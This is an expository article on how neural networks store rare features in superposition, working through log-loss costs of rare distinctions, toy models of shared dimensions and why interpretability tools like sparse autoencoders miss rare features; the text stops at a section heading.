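# Rare features in neural networks: why they are cheap to store in superposition and hard to recover

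## Features, superposition and what "rare" means

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and later layers compute only from those numbers. Any information the model has extracted from the text so far, such as that it is in French or about a certain part of San Francisco, must therefore be present in the activations in some form. Interpretability researchers try to find out how the activations represent this information.

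The GPT-2, Gemma and Llama models in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) represent each token with 768, 2,304 and 4,096 numbers, respectively, but a model that writes competently about the world has to distinguish far more things than that. The usual explanation is superposition: networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting features share dimensions. Sharing causes the least interference when features are seldom active. This raises the question of whether networks store the rarest features in a noisier form than the rest, and whether this is why the tools for inspecting networks so often fail to find them.

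Three features serve as examples throughout: that the text is in French (common), that it mentions a particular San Francisco neighbourhood (uncommon), and that it mentions a single coffee shop there (very rare). The San Francisco examples come from a note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). His team had extracted 13 million features from Claude, including features for some of the city's neighbourhoods. But Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops, which suggested to Olah that a great many rarer features had not been found.

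### Features as directions

The activations for one token form a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, which is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. In the simplest account each feature $i$ has a direction in that space, a vector $w_i$ of length 1, and the activations are a weighted sum of the directions:

$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots + x_m w_m$$

Here $m$ is the number of features and $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on this token, which is zero when the feature is inactive. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this kind of representation linear. The step from feature values to activations has to be plain addition, but the rule that determines a feature's value, such as whether a text is in French, can be arbitrarily complicated.

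There is less agreement on what should count as a feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) allows any function from texts to numbers, whether or not a model represents it. Elhage and colleagues thought such a definition too broad, since a mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify as well as "cat" does. Limiting features to properties that people understand would exclude those nobody has understood yet. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards a third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote its own neuron. This definition is hard to apply to rare features, because nobody can say how large a network would have to be to devote a neuron to a particular coffee shop. Here, a feature means a property of the input that a network represents, in the simplest case as one direction. Some features may need several dimensions,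 as the days of the week would if a network arranged them along a continuous curve. Olah argues that most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change, provided that features still combine by addition.

A later layer that needs to know whether the text is in French has to get $x_i$ back out of $h$, and so does a researcher. That operation is a readout. The simplest readout is projection: take the inner product of $h$ with $w_i$, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Putting the sum above into this gives

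$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle\, x_j$$

The overlap of two feature directions is their inner product $\langle w_i, w_j\rangle$, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. Everything after $x_i$ is interference, the error in reading one feature caused by its overlaps with other active features.

### Three directions in a plane

A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, so a network with more features than dimensions must let some of them overlap. The smallest useful picture is three features in a plane, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through. Place the directions 120 degrees apart: French at $(1, 0)$, the neighbourhood at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and the coffee shop at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Any two of them overlap by $-\tfrac12$. Projection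 then gives these readings, with each active feature at strength 1:

| Active features | French reads | Neighbourhood reads | Coffee shop reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| French and neighbourhood | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only French is active, the readings for the other two features are negative when they should be zero. If feature values are never negative, a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes this error completely, so three features fit into two dimensions without error when only one is active. In a French text about the neighbourhood, both active features are read at half strength. In a French review that names both the shop and its neighbourhood, the three directions cancel. The activations are then the same as for a text with none of the features, so any readout gives the same result for both texts.

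The damage from interference depends on how often features that share dimensions are active at the same time. Features for a coffee shop and its neighbourhood would be poor candidates for sharing, because the two are likely to appear in the same text.

Real activation spaces have far more dimensions than a plane. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a known result that when features far outnumber the $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap between their unit vectors cannot fall below about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For Gemma's 2,304 dimensions that is 1/48, or about 0.02, compared with ½ in the plane. Random directions typically overlap by about the same amount. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of directions whose overlaps stay below a fixed small value grows exponentially with $d$, so a network is unlikely to run out of directions for features, though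 the features that are active still cause interference.

The amount of interference also depends on the readout. Garg and colleagues distinguish the direction along which a network writes a feature from the probe, the vector that a later layer or a researcher uses to read it. If two features in a plane have directions that are neither parallel nor perpendicular, they interfere when each is read by projecting onto its own direction, but well-chosen probes read both perfectly. No set of linear probes can do this for three features in a plane that vary freely. Shi and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which two independent features point in opposite directions along a single line. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are, while a ReLU readout approaches perfect recovery as they become rarer. So a researcher whose linear probe for the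 coffee shop scores poorly has not shown that the model lacks the feature.

### Log-loss and divergence

Training adjusts a language model to make its log-loss small. The log-loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came, and the figure that researchers report is the average over many tokens. Write $P$ for the true probabilities of the next token in some context and $Q$ for the model's. The expected log-loss in that context splits into two parts:

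$$-\sum_y P(y)\log Q(y) \;=\; -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y) \;+\; \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can remove. The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Averaged over contexts, it is the excess log-loss, or how much higher the model's log-loss is than that of the best possible predictor.

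Suppose the word after one coffee shop's name is "Valencia" with probability 0.9 and "Mission" with probability 0.1, and the probabilities are reversed for another shop. A difference like this between two contexts, which changes the correct prediction, is called a distinction. A model that treats the two shops the same and gives each street a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whenever either name appears. The effect on the average divergence depends on how often the names appear.

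### Three quantities that go by the name of rarity

Papers on superposition use "sparse" and "rare" for three different quantities, and switching between them causes a good deal of confusion. Some useful measurements of these quantities come from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions from examples and rebuilds a model's activations as a sum of a few of them. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Researchers hope that latents match the model's own features, but nothing guarantees it.

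The number of features active at once, $k$, is a property of the input and sets how many terms the interference sum has. If features overlap by 1/48 with random signs, one other active feature of strength 1 causes an error of about 0.02, and a hundred cause a typical error of $\sqrt{100}/48$, or about 0.21. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error tolerance, a width of order $k^2 \log m$ is enough for linear probes to read any $k$ active features out of $m$. By that formula, squaring the number of stored features, $m$, doubles the width, while doubling $k$ quadruples it.

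A feature's firing frequency, $p$, is the share of tokens on which it is active. W3Techs (2026) puts French at 4.5 per cent of websites as of April 2025, and OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts it at 3.42 per cent of web pages. These suggest roughly $p = 0.04$ for French, although they count sites and pages rather than tokens, and training text is not the whole web. The frequencies of the other two features have to be assumed. One token in a million will do for the neighbourhood, and one in a hundred million is reasonable for the coffee shop, because Olah guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets, parks and the like.

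The average number of features active at once is the sum of all the firing frequencies, but we can infer little about any one frequency from that sum. For the Gemma model, the narrative study used autoencoders with about 16,000 latents, of which roughly 100 were active on a token, so the average latent fired on about 0.6 per cent of tokens. The largest autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) had 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on a token, so the average latent fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. Between the two cases, $k$ differs by at most about a factor of three, while the average $p$ differs by a factor of several hundred. These latents come from two different models, so we can't draw exact conclusions about features from the comparison, but it does show that $k$ and the average $p$ are only loosely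 related.

A feature can also be rare relative to the other features, and this is what "rare feature" means from here on. Suppose there are a thousand features, of which one is active on average. If all are equally frequent, each fires on 0.1 per cent of inputs, so every feature is seldom active but none is rarer than the others. If frequency is instead inversely proportional to rank, as in one of the set-ups of Liu and colleagues, the most common feature fires on 13 per cent of inputs and the least common on 0.013 per cent. The average $k$ is the same in both cases.

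In most of their experiments, Elhage and colleagues gave all features the same frequency and varied their importance, which is a weight on the error. Their finding that sparse features come to share dimensions is therefore good evidence about features that are all equally rare, but not direct evidence that a rare feature, such as a coffee shop, is represented less well than a common one, such as French.

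### The argument to be tested

Put together, these ideas suggest an argument about rare structure that runs in four steps:

1. Rare distinctions are worth little log-loss.
2. Sparse features can share dimensions cheaply.
3. So networks store rare structure with more noise than common structure.
4. So interpretability tools miss it.

Each step can fail separately. Log-loss is an average, so an error that almost never occurs barely changes it, but a model may face an enormous number of rare distinctions, and the total value of learning them may not be small. Features can share dimensions with little interference only if few of them are active together. Even if the coffee shop feature rarely fires, many other features may be active on the tokens that mention the shop.

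A feature's rarity does not by itself make its storage noisier. In the projection formula, the error in reading the coffee shop feature depends on which other features are active and how much they overlap with it, not on how often the coffee shop appears. Rare features come out noisier only if training gives them worse overlaps or weaker directions than common ones. Training might instead spread the interference evenly, or leave rare features out altogether, which would make them absent rather than noisy. Liu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between weak superposition, in which a network stores only the most frequent features, and strong superposition, in which it stores all of them with overlap.

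Tools can miss a feature even when the network stores it well. One reason, given in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow (2026)*, is that the average training signal correcting the autoencoder's direction for an isolated feature shrinks in proportion to how often the feature fires. With the frequencies assumed above, the coffee-shop feature would get a correction four million times smaller than the French feature for the same error. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that activations are an exact sum of feature directions, with no storage noise. They prove that, under certain conditions, autoencoders recover more features as they get larger, starting with the most prevalent. A small autoencoder would therefore find the French feature and miss the coffee-shop feature, even without noise.

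## What a rare distinction is worth in log-loss

The first step of the argument is that learning a rare distinction reduces a model's log-loss only slightly. We can calculate the reduction, both for a single distinction and for a great many together.

### Treating different contexts alike

Suppose that a model cannot tell several contexts apart and gives the same next-token probabilities $Q$ in all of them. Write $w_z$ for the share of tokens that fall in context $z$, $P_z$ for the true probabilities there, and $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ for the divergence of $Q$ from $P$. The excess log-loss splits into two parts:

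$$\sum_z w_z\,\mathrm{KL}(P_z\,\|\,Q)\;=\;\sum_z w_z\,\mathrm{KL}(P_z\,\|\,M)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,Q),\qquad M=\sum_z w_z P_z$$

Here $M$ is the mixture of the true probabilities, weighted by how often each context occurs. The last term is zero only when $Q = M$, so the mixture is the best prediction for a model that merges the contexts. The first term on the right is the extra loss from merging them. It equals the mutual information between the context and the next token, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about what comes next.

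When texts mention the two coffee shops on Valencia and Mission equally often, this loss is the 0.37 nats per mention calculated earlier, or 0.53 bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If one shop comes up nine times as often as the other, the mixture moves towards the common shop and the average loss falls to 0.21 bits. That average combines a loss of 0.04 bits for each mention of the common shop with 1.79 bits for each mention of the rare one.

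Now merge one rare context, which covers a share $e$ of all tokens, with everything else. Two upper bounds apply to the cost:

$$\text{cost}\;\le\; e\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{rare}}\,\|\,P_{\text{common}}),\qquad \text{cost}\;\le\; h(e)=e\log_2\frac{1}{e}+(1-e)\log_2\frac{1}{1-e}$$

The first bound comes from a model that predicts $P_{\text{common}}$ everywhere. It has no extra loss on common tokens, and on the remaining share $e$ its average extra loss is the divergence between the two predictions. The mixture does at least as well. The second bound holds because the mixture gives every next token at least $e$ times the probability that $P_{\text{rare}}$ gives it, so its extra loss in the rare context is at most $\log_2(1/e)$ bits. Likewise, its extra loss in the common context is at most $\log_2(1/(1-e))$ bits. Weighting these limits by how often each context occurs gives an average of $h(e)$,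 the binary entropy of $e$. The average extra loss equals $h(e)$ when the two contexts have no possible next token in common.

A divergence of 5 bits means, roughly, that the model gives the true next token a probability 32 times too small. With the frequencies assumed earlier, the bounds in bits per token are:

| Feature | Frequency | Bound at a divergence of 5 bits | Bound at any divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
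| French | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Neighbourhood | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Coffee shop | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

For comparison, Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English at 0.6 to 1.0 bits per letter (recounted in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026). At four or five characters per token, that is 2 to 5 bits per token. If the divergence is 5 bits, the neighbourhood therefore accounts for one or two millionths of the total.

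Even these bounds are loose. A model without a feature for one coffee shop may still detect that the text is about a coffee shop in San Francisco, and will then predict what usually follows the name of such a shop. The divergence should be measured from this prediction, which is likely to be much closer to the truth than an average over all text. The frequency $e$ should also count only the tokens on which the distinction changes the prediction. A review may mention the shop throughout, but most of its words would be the same for any other shop.

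### Information from distant text

A model that uses only the last $\ell$ tokens also merges contexts, because it makes the same prediction for all histories that end in the same $\ell$ tokens. The merging formula then gives the increase in log-loss from ignoring the older text, which is the mutual information between that text and the next token, given the last $\ell$ tokens.

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) proved a limit on this excess loss in *Prediction with a Short Memory*. If the mutual information between a sequence's whole past and whole future is a finite number, $I$, the best predictor with a window of $\ell$ tokens has an average log-loss at most $I/\ell$ above that of a predictor with the full history. This is because the text before a block of $\ell$ tokens contains at most $I$ bits of information about the block. Whenever the short-window predictor does worse than the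 full-history one, the token that appears reveals some of that information, and the short-window predictor can use it from then on. The excess losses across the block therefore add up to at most $I$.

If the first page of a text sets it in San Francisco, for example, later pages will mention streets and parks from which a predictor can work out the city again. If a hidden process with a million possible states generates the text, $I$ is at most 20 bits, so limiting the predictor to a window of 2,000 tokens raises its average loss by at most 0.01 bits per token, however long each state lasts.

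The proof assumes the predictor knows the true probabilities after every possible window. Nobody could learn these by counting, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{15}$ windows of just three tokens. So the theorem puts an upper limit on how much distant text can improve prediction, but it doesn't give a practical way to predict.

It is also doubtful that $I$ is finite for language. In *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), Scheibner, Smith and Bialek gave four language models more and more context from web pages, and the log-loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters. Lufkin and colleagues used larger models and long documents, and found that the drop in log-loss from longer context follows the same form at every length they measured. By their theory, the mutual information between a stretch of text of length $C$ and the equally long stretch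 after it then grows as $C^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and does not level off. They used language models' predictions in place of the true probabilities, and they caution that the result need not equal or bound the mutual information itself.

If the power law holds at all lengths, a weaker version of the limit still holds. The information that the past gives about the next $\ell$ tokens replaces $I$, so the average extra log-loss from using a short window shrinks like $\ell^{\beta-1}$ instead of $\ell^{-1}$. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, estimated how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context grows, and found an exponent of 0.265 for Wikipedia text. At that rate, doubling the window reduces the extra loss by about 17 per cent, whereas it halves the limit $I/\ell$.

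The gains are also uneven across tokens, which the average doesn't show. As Scheibner and colleagues lengthened the context, a growing share of tokens became almost perfectly predictable, and this accounted for about half of the fall in the model's average uncertainty. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and tracked its progress. It soon came close to its final performance on short contexts but improved much more slowly on long ones. Here, information with low average value was also learned late, although this is evidence about distance in the text, not about rare features as such.

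### Adding up the tail

Suppose there are a billion features and the frequency of each is inversely proportional to its rank. The thousand most common then account for 35 per cent of all firings, the next 999,000 for 32 per cent, and the remaining 999 million for another 32 per cent. Every thousandfold step in rank adds about the same amount because it contains about a thousand times as many features as the step before, each firing about a thousandth as often on average.

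If one feature is active per token on average, the millionth feature fires on about one token in 21 million. If each missed firing adds 5 bits of loss, missing that feature alone adds $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ bits per token, while missing every feature after it adds 1.6 bits per token. A network that drops those later features incurs this total loss, as in the weak superposition of Liu and colleagues. If the network stores them with overlap, the loss comes from interference instead.

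Adding losses in this way assumes that the distinctions matter on different tokens or contribute separate information, but many do not. Once a model has identified the neighbourhood, for example, identifying the coffee shop reduces the loss by less. The total value of all distinctions can never exceed the uncertainty about the next token that a model would face with no context, so if dozens of features are active at once, they cannot each be worth 5 bits. Their average value per firing must be much smaller, but the tail's share of the total can still be large.

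That share depends heavily on how fast frequency falls with rank. If frequency were proportional to $1/\text{rank}^2$, features past the millionth would account for less than one firing in a million. So whether rare distinctions matter in total depends on how features are distributed in language, and we have only indirect evidence about that.

### The quantization model and its tests

The best-known attempt to infer this distribution from the behaviour of language models is *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Michaud, Liu and colleagues. Its starting point is a scaling law, the regularity that a model's loss falls as a power of its size or of the amount of training data. Michaud and colleagues proposed that models learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they called quanta, and that each quantum is either learned or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first,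 and the frequency with which prediction uses the $k$-th quantum follows a power law:

$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)},\qquad L_n-L_\infty=(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k\;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss after learning $n$ quanta, and $b$ and $a$ are the losses on the relevant tokens before and after a quantum is learned, so the excess loss is a sum over the quanta not yet learned. If every quantum uses the same number of parameters, the loss falls as a power of model size with the same exponent, $\alpha$. If every quantum needs the same number of training examples, the loss falls as a power of the amount of data with the smaller exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.

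Michaud and colleagues first built a task where all this holds by design. It had 500 subtasks with power-law frequencies, and small networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. Across the first six sizes of the Pythia language models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies a slope of −1.083 for the frequencies of the quanta. To check this, they grouped 10,000 tokens by how the loss on each would change the smallest model's weights, in the hope that tokens in a group would depend on the same skill. Group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, which they considered compatible with the prediction because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

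For rare features, that uncertainty is very large. By the model's formula, a slope of −1.083 puts 30 per cent of all use past the millionth quantum, and a slope of −1.24 puts 3 per cent there. The measurement is therefore consistent with a tail that matters a great deal or hardly at all.

Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that networks learn everything in discrete steps. On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes rather than at just one. They could explain this if such tokens depend on many quanta, but noted that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

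Later work has found more evidence of stepwise learning. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and fitted each token's loss with an S-shaped curve that has a single drop. The drop times had a heavy-tailed distribution, and this distribution and a single shared drop shape were enough to reproduce how fast the average loss fell. The loss on a given token also tended to drop at the same point in independent runs, which suggests that the timing depends more on the token than on chance. But a curve with one drop captures only the largest change, so a good fit does not show that predicting each token depends on a single skill. A late drop also does not necessarily mean that a distinction is rare, because a common pattern may take a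 long time to learn if it is complicated.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes a finer method, which splits the loss both by example and by direction in weight space. Some of the resulting clusters correspond to recognisable skills that appear at particular moments in training, even where the overall loss shows no jump. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), by contrast, describes networks as learning many quanta gradually and in parallel. The tail can account for much of the loss in either case, so whether learning is sudden or gradual matters less here than what determines its order.

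In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a better rule than frequency alone for predicting which features a network keeps. In a simplified setting with many regression tasks, they prove that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the frequency of the task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. In their experiments with 32 such tasks, narrow networks failed on the rare ones, even when trained ten times longer. Similarly, when they mixed new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned the tasks that were both infrequent and complex.

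The regression theorem is about squared error, but the product has the same form as the first bound above, frequency times divergence. By that measure, a feature for a coffee shop that reduces log-loss by 5 bits on one token in a hundred million has the same priority as a feature for a nuance that reduces it by 0.05 bits on one token in a million. A rare feature can therefore come early in the order if it reduces the loss enough each time it is used.

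According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts the scaling exponent for model size but usually underestimates the one for training steps, so the loss falls faster during training than it predicts. The model also fails when frequency is exactly proportional to 1/rank. It gives an exponent of zero in that case because the loss falls logarithmically, not as a power law. In the billion-feature example, each thousandfold increase in the number of learned features removes the same amount of loss.

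A scaling law may not require a list of rare skills. A model can detect a correlation between distant tokens only when the correlation is stronger than the sampling noise in the training data. More data reduce the noise, which lets the model use longer contexts. Cagnetta and colleagues used this to predict the scaling exponent for training data, without fitting any parameters, from measurements of how fast correlations fade with distance and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls with context length. Small models trained on short stories and on Wikipedia text closely matched the predictions. The theory covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance, and they tested it only on those two datasets. Still, it means that a power law in the loss is not by itself evidence for a power law in the frequencies of features.

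The two explanations may be related. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects them by reasoning from Zipf's law, the power-law distribution of word frequencies, to the growth of vocabulary with text length. If the total entropy of the text grows in a similar way, scaling laws follow once data, parameters or computing power are limited. Each step needs its own assumptions, but on this account rare words and long-range information would both come from the same statistical structure.

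### Frequency and consequence

Log-loss weights each distinction by how often it matters in the training text, which may be very different from how much it matters to the model's users. A warning that two drugs are dangerous together could matter for as few tokens as the name of a coffee shop. If the divergence is also the same, a model that misses the warning has the same excess log-loss as one that misses the name.

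Even when nobody is in danger, a rare distinction can matter more in use than in training. Suppose someone builds a city guide on a language model, and one token in a thousand depends on the coffee shop. The merging formula still applies, but $e$ is now $10^{-3}$ instead of $10^{-8}$, so missing the distinction adds 100,000 times as much log-loss as in training.

Sharan and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their theorem. They argued that average error may be the wrong measure for tasks that depend on long-range structure, such as understanding a story, because a predictor with a short memory can do well on average. Average error puts too much weight on guessing common words like "a" and "the". They suggested scoring models only at chosen points in a text, as a question-answering test does, or giving more weight to less common observations.

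The log-loss a rare feature saves is a guide to how strongly training favours it, but not to how much it matters if an interpretability tool misses the feature.

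## What it costs to store a feature in a shared dimension

A network gains from storing a rare feature only if the feature reduces log-loss by more than its interference increases it. Because a rare feature reduces the loss only slightly, even a little interference could outweigh the benefit. The second step of the argument is that sparsity keeps the increase small enough. Whether it does depends on the sign of the overlaps, the readout and how many features are active at once. We can calculate each of these effects in a toy model.

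### A network that only stores and restores

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to pass a list of feature values through a narrow layer and restore it on the other side. The input $x$ has $m$ entries, one for each feature. Each entry is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. The network computes

$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

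The matrix $W$ has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, with $d$ smaller than $m$, and its column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. These directions need not have length 1, and a length near zero means that the network does not store the feature. Multiplying $h$ by $W^{\top}$ is the projection readout from earlier, applied to all the features at once. The network then adds a bias $b_i$, which is a learned constant, to each reading and applies the ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance $I_i$:

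$$L = \mathbb{E}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

The network receives the features ready-made, so all it has to learn is how to store them.

Making features rarer can let a network store more of them in the same number of dimensions. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions for five features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

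### The loss by number of active features

To see why, Elhage and colleagues split the average loss according to how many features are active:

$$L=\sum_{k=0}^{m} p^k(1-p)^{m-k}L_k$$

Here $L_k$ adds up the losses over all the ways in which exactly $k$ features can be active. When none is active, the only possible error comes from positive biases. When exactly one is active, with value 1, the loss is

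$$L_1=\sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\bigr)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j+b_j)^2$$

The first sum is the error in reading the active feature, which is large if the network has not stored that feature. The second sum is interference, meaning false readings on inactive features.

As $p$ approaches zero, the terms for no active feature and one active feature come to dominate the loss, but only once $p$ is much smaller than $1/m$. With a thousand features that each fire on 0.1 per cent of inputs, 37 per cent of inputs have no active feature, 37 per cent have one and 26 per cent have two or more. If a hundred features are active on average, as in the autoencoder for Gemma, practically no inputs have fewer than two. Elhage and colleagues argue that the one-feature term can still matter, because their trained networks often arranged features in small groups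 that overlapped only within the group. The number of active features then matters only within each group.

### Why a linear readout gains nothing from sharing

Without the ReLU, the loss takes a similar form, which Elhage and colleagues adapted from earlier work on linear networks:

$$L\;\sim\;\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

Every overlap now adds to the loss, whatever its sign. If three equally important features share a plane, dropping one gives a loss of 1. Storing all three as unit vectors 120 degrees apart gives a loss of 1.5, because there are six ordered pairs and each contributes $(\tfrac12)^2$. Shortening the vectors to a squared length of ⅔ reduces the interference but also weakens the readings, and the total loss is exactly 1, the same as for dropping a feature.

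Shi and colleagues show that when $m$ uncorrelated features with equal variance are stored in $d$ dimensions, any linear readout leaves an error of at least $m-d$ times the variance of one feature, even if it reads along different directions from those in which the network writes. Dropping $m-d$ features gives this minimum error. When some features are more important than others, the best linear network keeps the $d$ most important and drops the rest. This solution is the same at every level of sparsity.

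Sparsity does not help a linear network, because even a single active feature causes false readings on every feature that overlaps with it. If all the features become half as frequent, the loss from interference and the loss from dropping a feature both halve, so their ratio stays the same.

### What the ReLU and the bias remove

The ReLU breaks this tie by setting negative outputs to zero. As with the three directions in a plane, negative interference then causes no error as long as only one feature is active, which explains why the networks trained by Elhage and colleagues tended to learn arrangements with negative overlaps.

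Positive overlaps survive the ReLU, but a negative bias can push small ones below zero. In the pentagon, each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. Suppose the network raises the squared lengths to 1.45 and sets every bias to −0.45. A feature with value 1 then has a reading of 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours have readings of 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 = 0. This removes the interference from a single active feature but makes the readings of weaker values too low. A value of 0.5 gives a reading of 0.28, and any value below 0.31 gives zero.

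If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, the mean squared error for each active feature is then 0.032. It would be 0.064 with unit lengths and no bias, and 0.33 if the network dropped the feature. Elhage and colleagues found a compromise in the pentagons they trained, with a slight negative bias and lengths adjusted to make up for it.

### Two features on one line

The smallest example of sharing is two features in one dimension with $W=[1,-1]$, which Elhage and colleagues call antipodal. The illustrative calculation below assumes that there is no bias, that the two features are active independently with frequencies $p_1$ and $p_2$, and that an active feature's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

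The layer holds the single number $h=x_1-x_2$, and the two readings are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. If only one feature is active, both readings are exact. If both are active, with values of 0.8 and 0.3 for example, the readings are 0.5 and 0. Each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform values is ⅙ on average, and the square of one uniform value is ⅓, which gives

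$$\text{cost of sharing}=\frac{p_1p_2\,(I_1+I_2)}{6},\qquad \text{cost of dropping feature 2}=\frac{I_2\,p_2}{3}$$

Sharing is therefore cheaper than dropping feature 2 when

$$p_1\,(I_1+I_2)<2I_2$$

The frequency of feature 2 cancels out, so the choice depends on how often feature 1 is active and on the two importances. If feature 2 becomes a thousand times rarer, the loss from dropping it falls by a factor of a thousand, but so does the rate at which it collides with feature 1. The network could also drop feature 1 and give the dimension to feature 2. Sharing beats that option when $p_2(I_1+I_2)<2I_1$, which easily holds if feature 2 is rare.

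Suppose the coffee shop feature shares a dimension with French, which is active on 4 per cent of tokens. If the two are equally important, sharing adds 4 per cent as much loss as dropping the coffee shop feature would. Sharing remains better until French is 49 times as important as the coffee shop feature. If the partner is instead an unrelated feature that fires on one token in a million, it can be almost two million times as important before sharing becomes worse. A rare feature therefore does best with a rare partner, because the loss from sharing, relative to dropping the feature, depends on the partner's frequency and not on the feature's own.

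This result holds only if the two features are independent. Otherwise, we have to replace $p_1$ with the probability that feature 1 is active when feature 2 is. For the coffee shop and its neighbourhood, that probability may be close to 1. Sharing a dimension then saves almost nothing if the features are equally important, however rare they both are.

The loss also depends on how feature values are distributed. In Shi and colleagues' version, features are either on or off, so both readings fall to zero when both features are on. If the two features are equally frequent and equally important, the expected loss is $2p^2$ from sharing and $p$ from dropping one feature, so sharing is worthwhile only if $p$ is below ½.

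Shi and colleagues also report a calculation by Tom McGrath for another arrangement, which suits features that are often active. Both features share the same direction with a weight of $1/\sqrt2$, so each reading is the average of the two values. Under the assumptions above, and with equal frequencies and importances, the expected loss is $p/3-p^2/4$. This is lower than the loss of the antipodal arrangement once $p$ exceeds 4/7, but far higher when the features are rare.

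### Positive overlap without a bias

Two features on a line can point in opposite directions, but among thousands of features in random directions, about half of all overlaps are positive. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ have a positive overlap $c$, are equally important and have no bias, and ignore the few tokens on which both are active. Whenever $j$ is active, the reading for $i$ is $c\,x_j$ when it should be zero. Storing $i$ therefore causes an error proportional to $c^2p_j$ in its own readings and another proportional to $c^2p_i$ in the readings of $j$. It saves an error proportional to $p_i$, so it is worthwhile only if

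$$p_i>\frac{c^2}{1-c^2}\,p_j\approx c^2p_j$$

The feature's own frequency does not cancel in this case, because false readings occur on tokens where the feature is absent, and a rarer feature is absent from at least as many tokens. A feature that overlaps with French by 1/48 would have to fire on more than one token in about 58,000 to be worth storing. The neighbourhood and coffee shop features are both much rarer than that.

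In a wide layer, the interference comes from many features at once. If $k$ features with random directions are active on a typical token, their squared overlaps with feature $i$ add up to about $k/d$, and the ReLU removes half of the resulting squared error. False readings on $i$ alone outweigh the benefit of storing it unless $p_i$ exceeds $k/2d$. With 20 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, this threshold is 0.4 per cent of tokens. By this rule, a network should drop almost every feature that people would ordinarily call uncommon. Such a layer can store rare features with little error only if something suppresses the false readings.

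### How wide a layer a threshold needs

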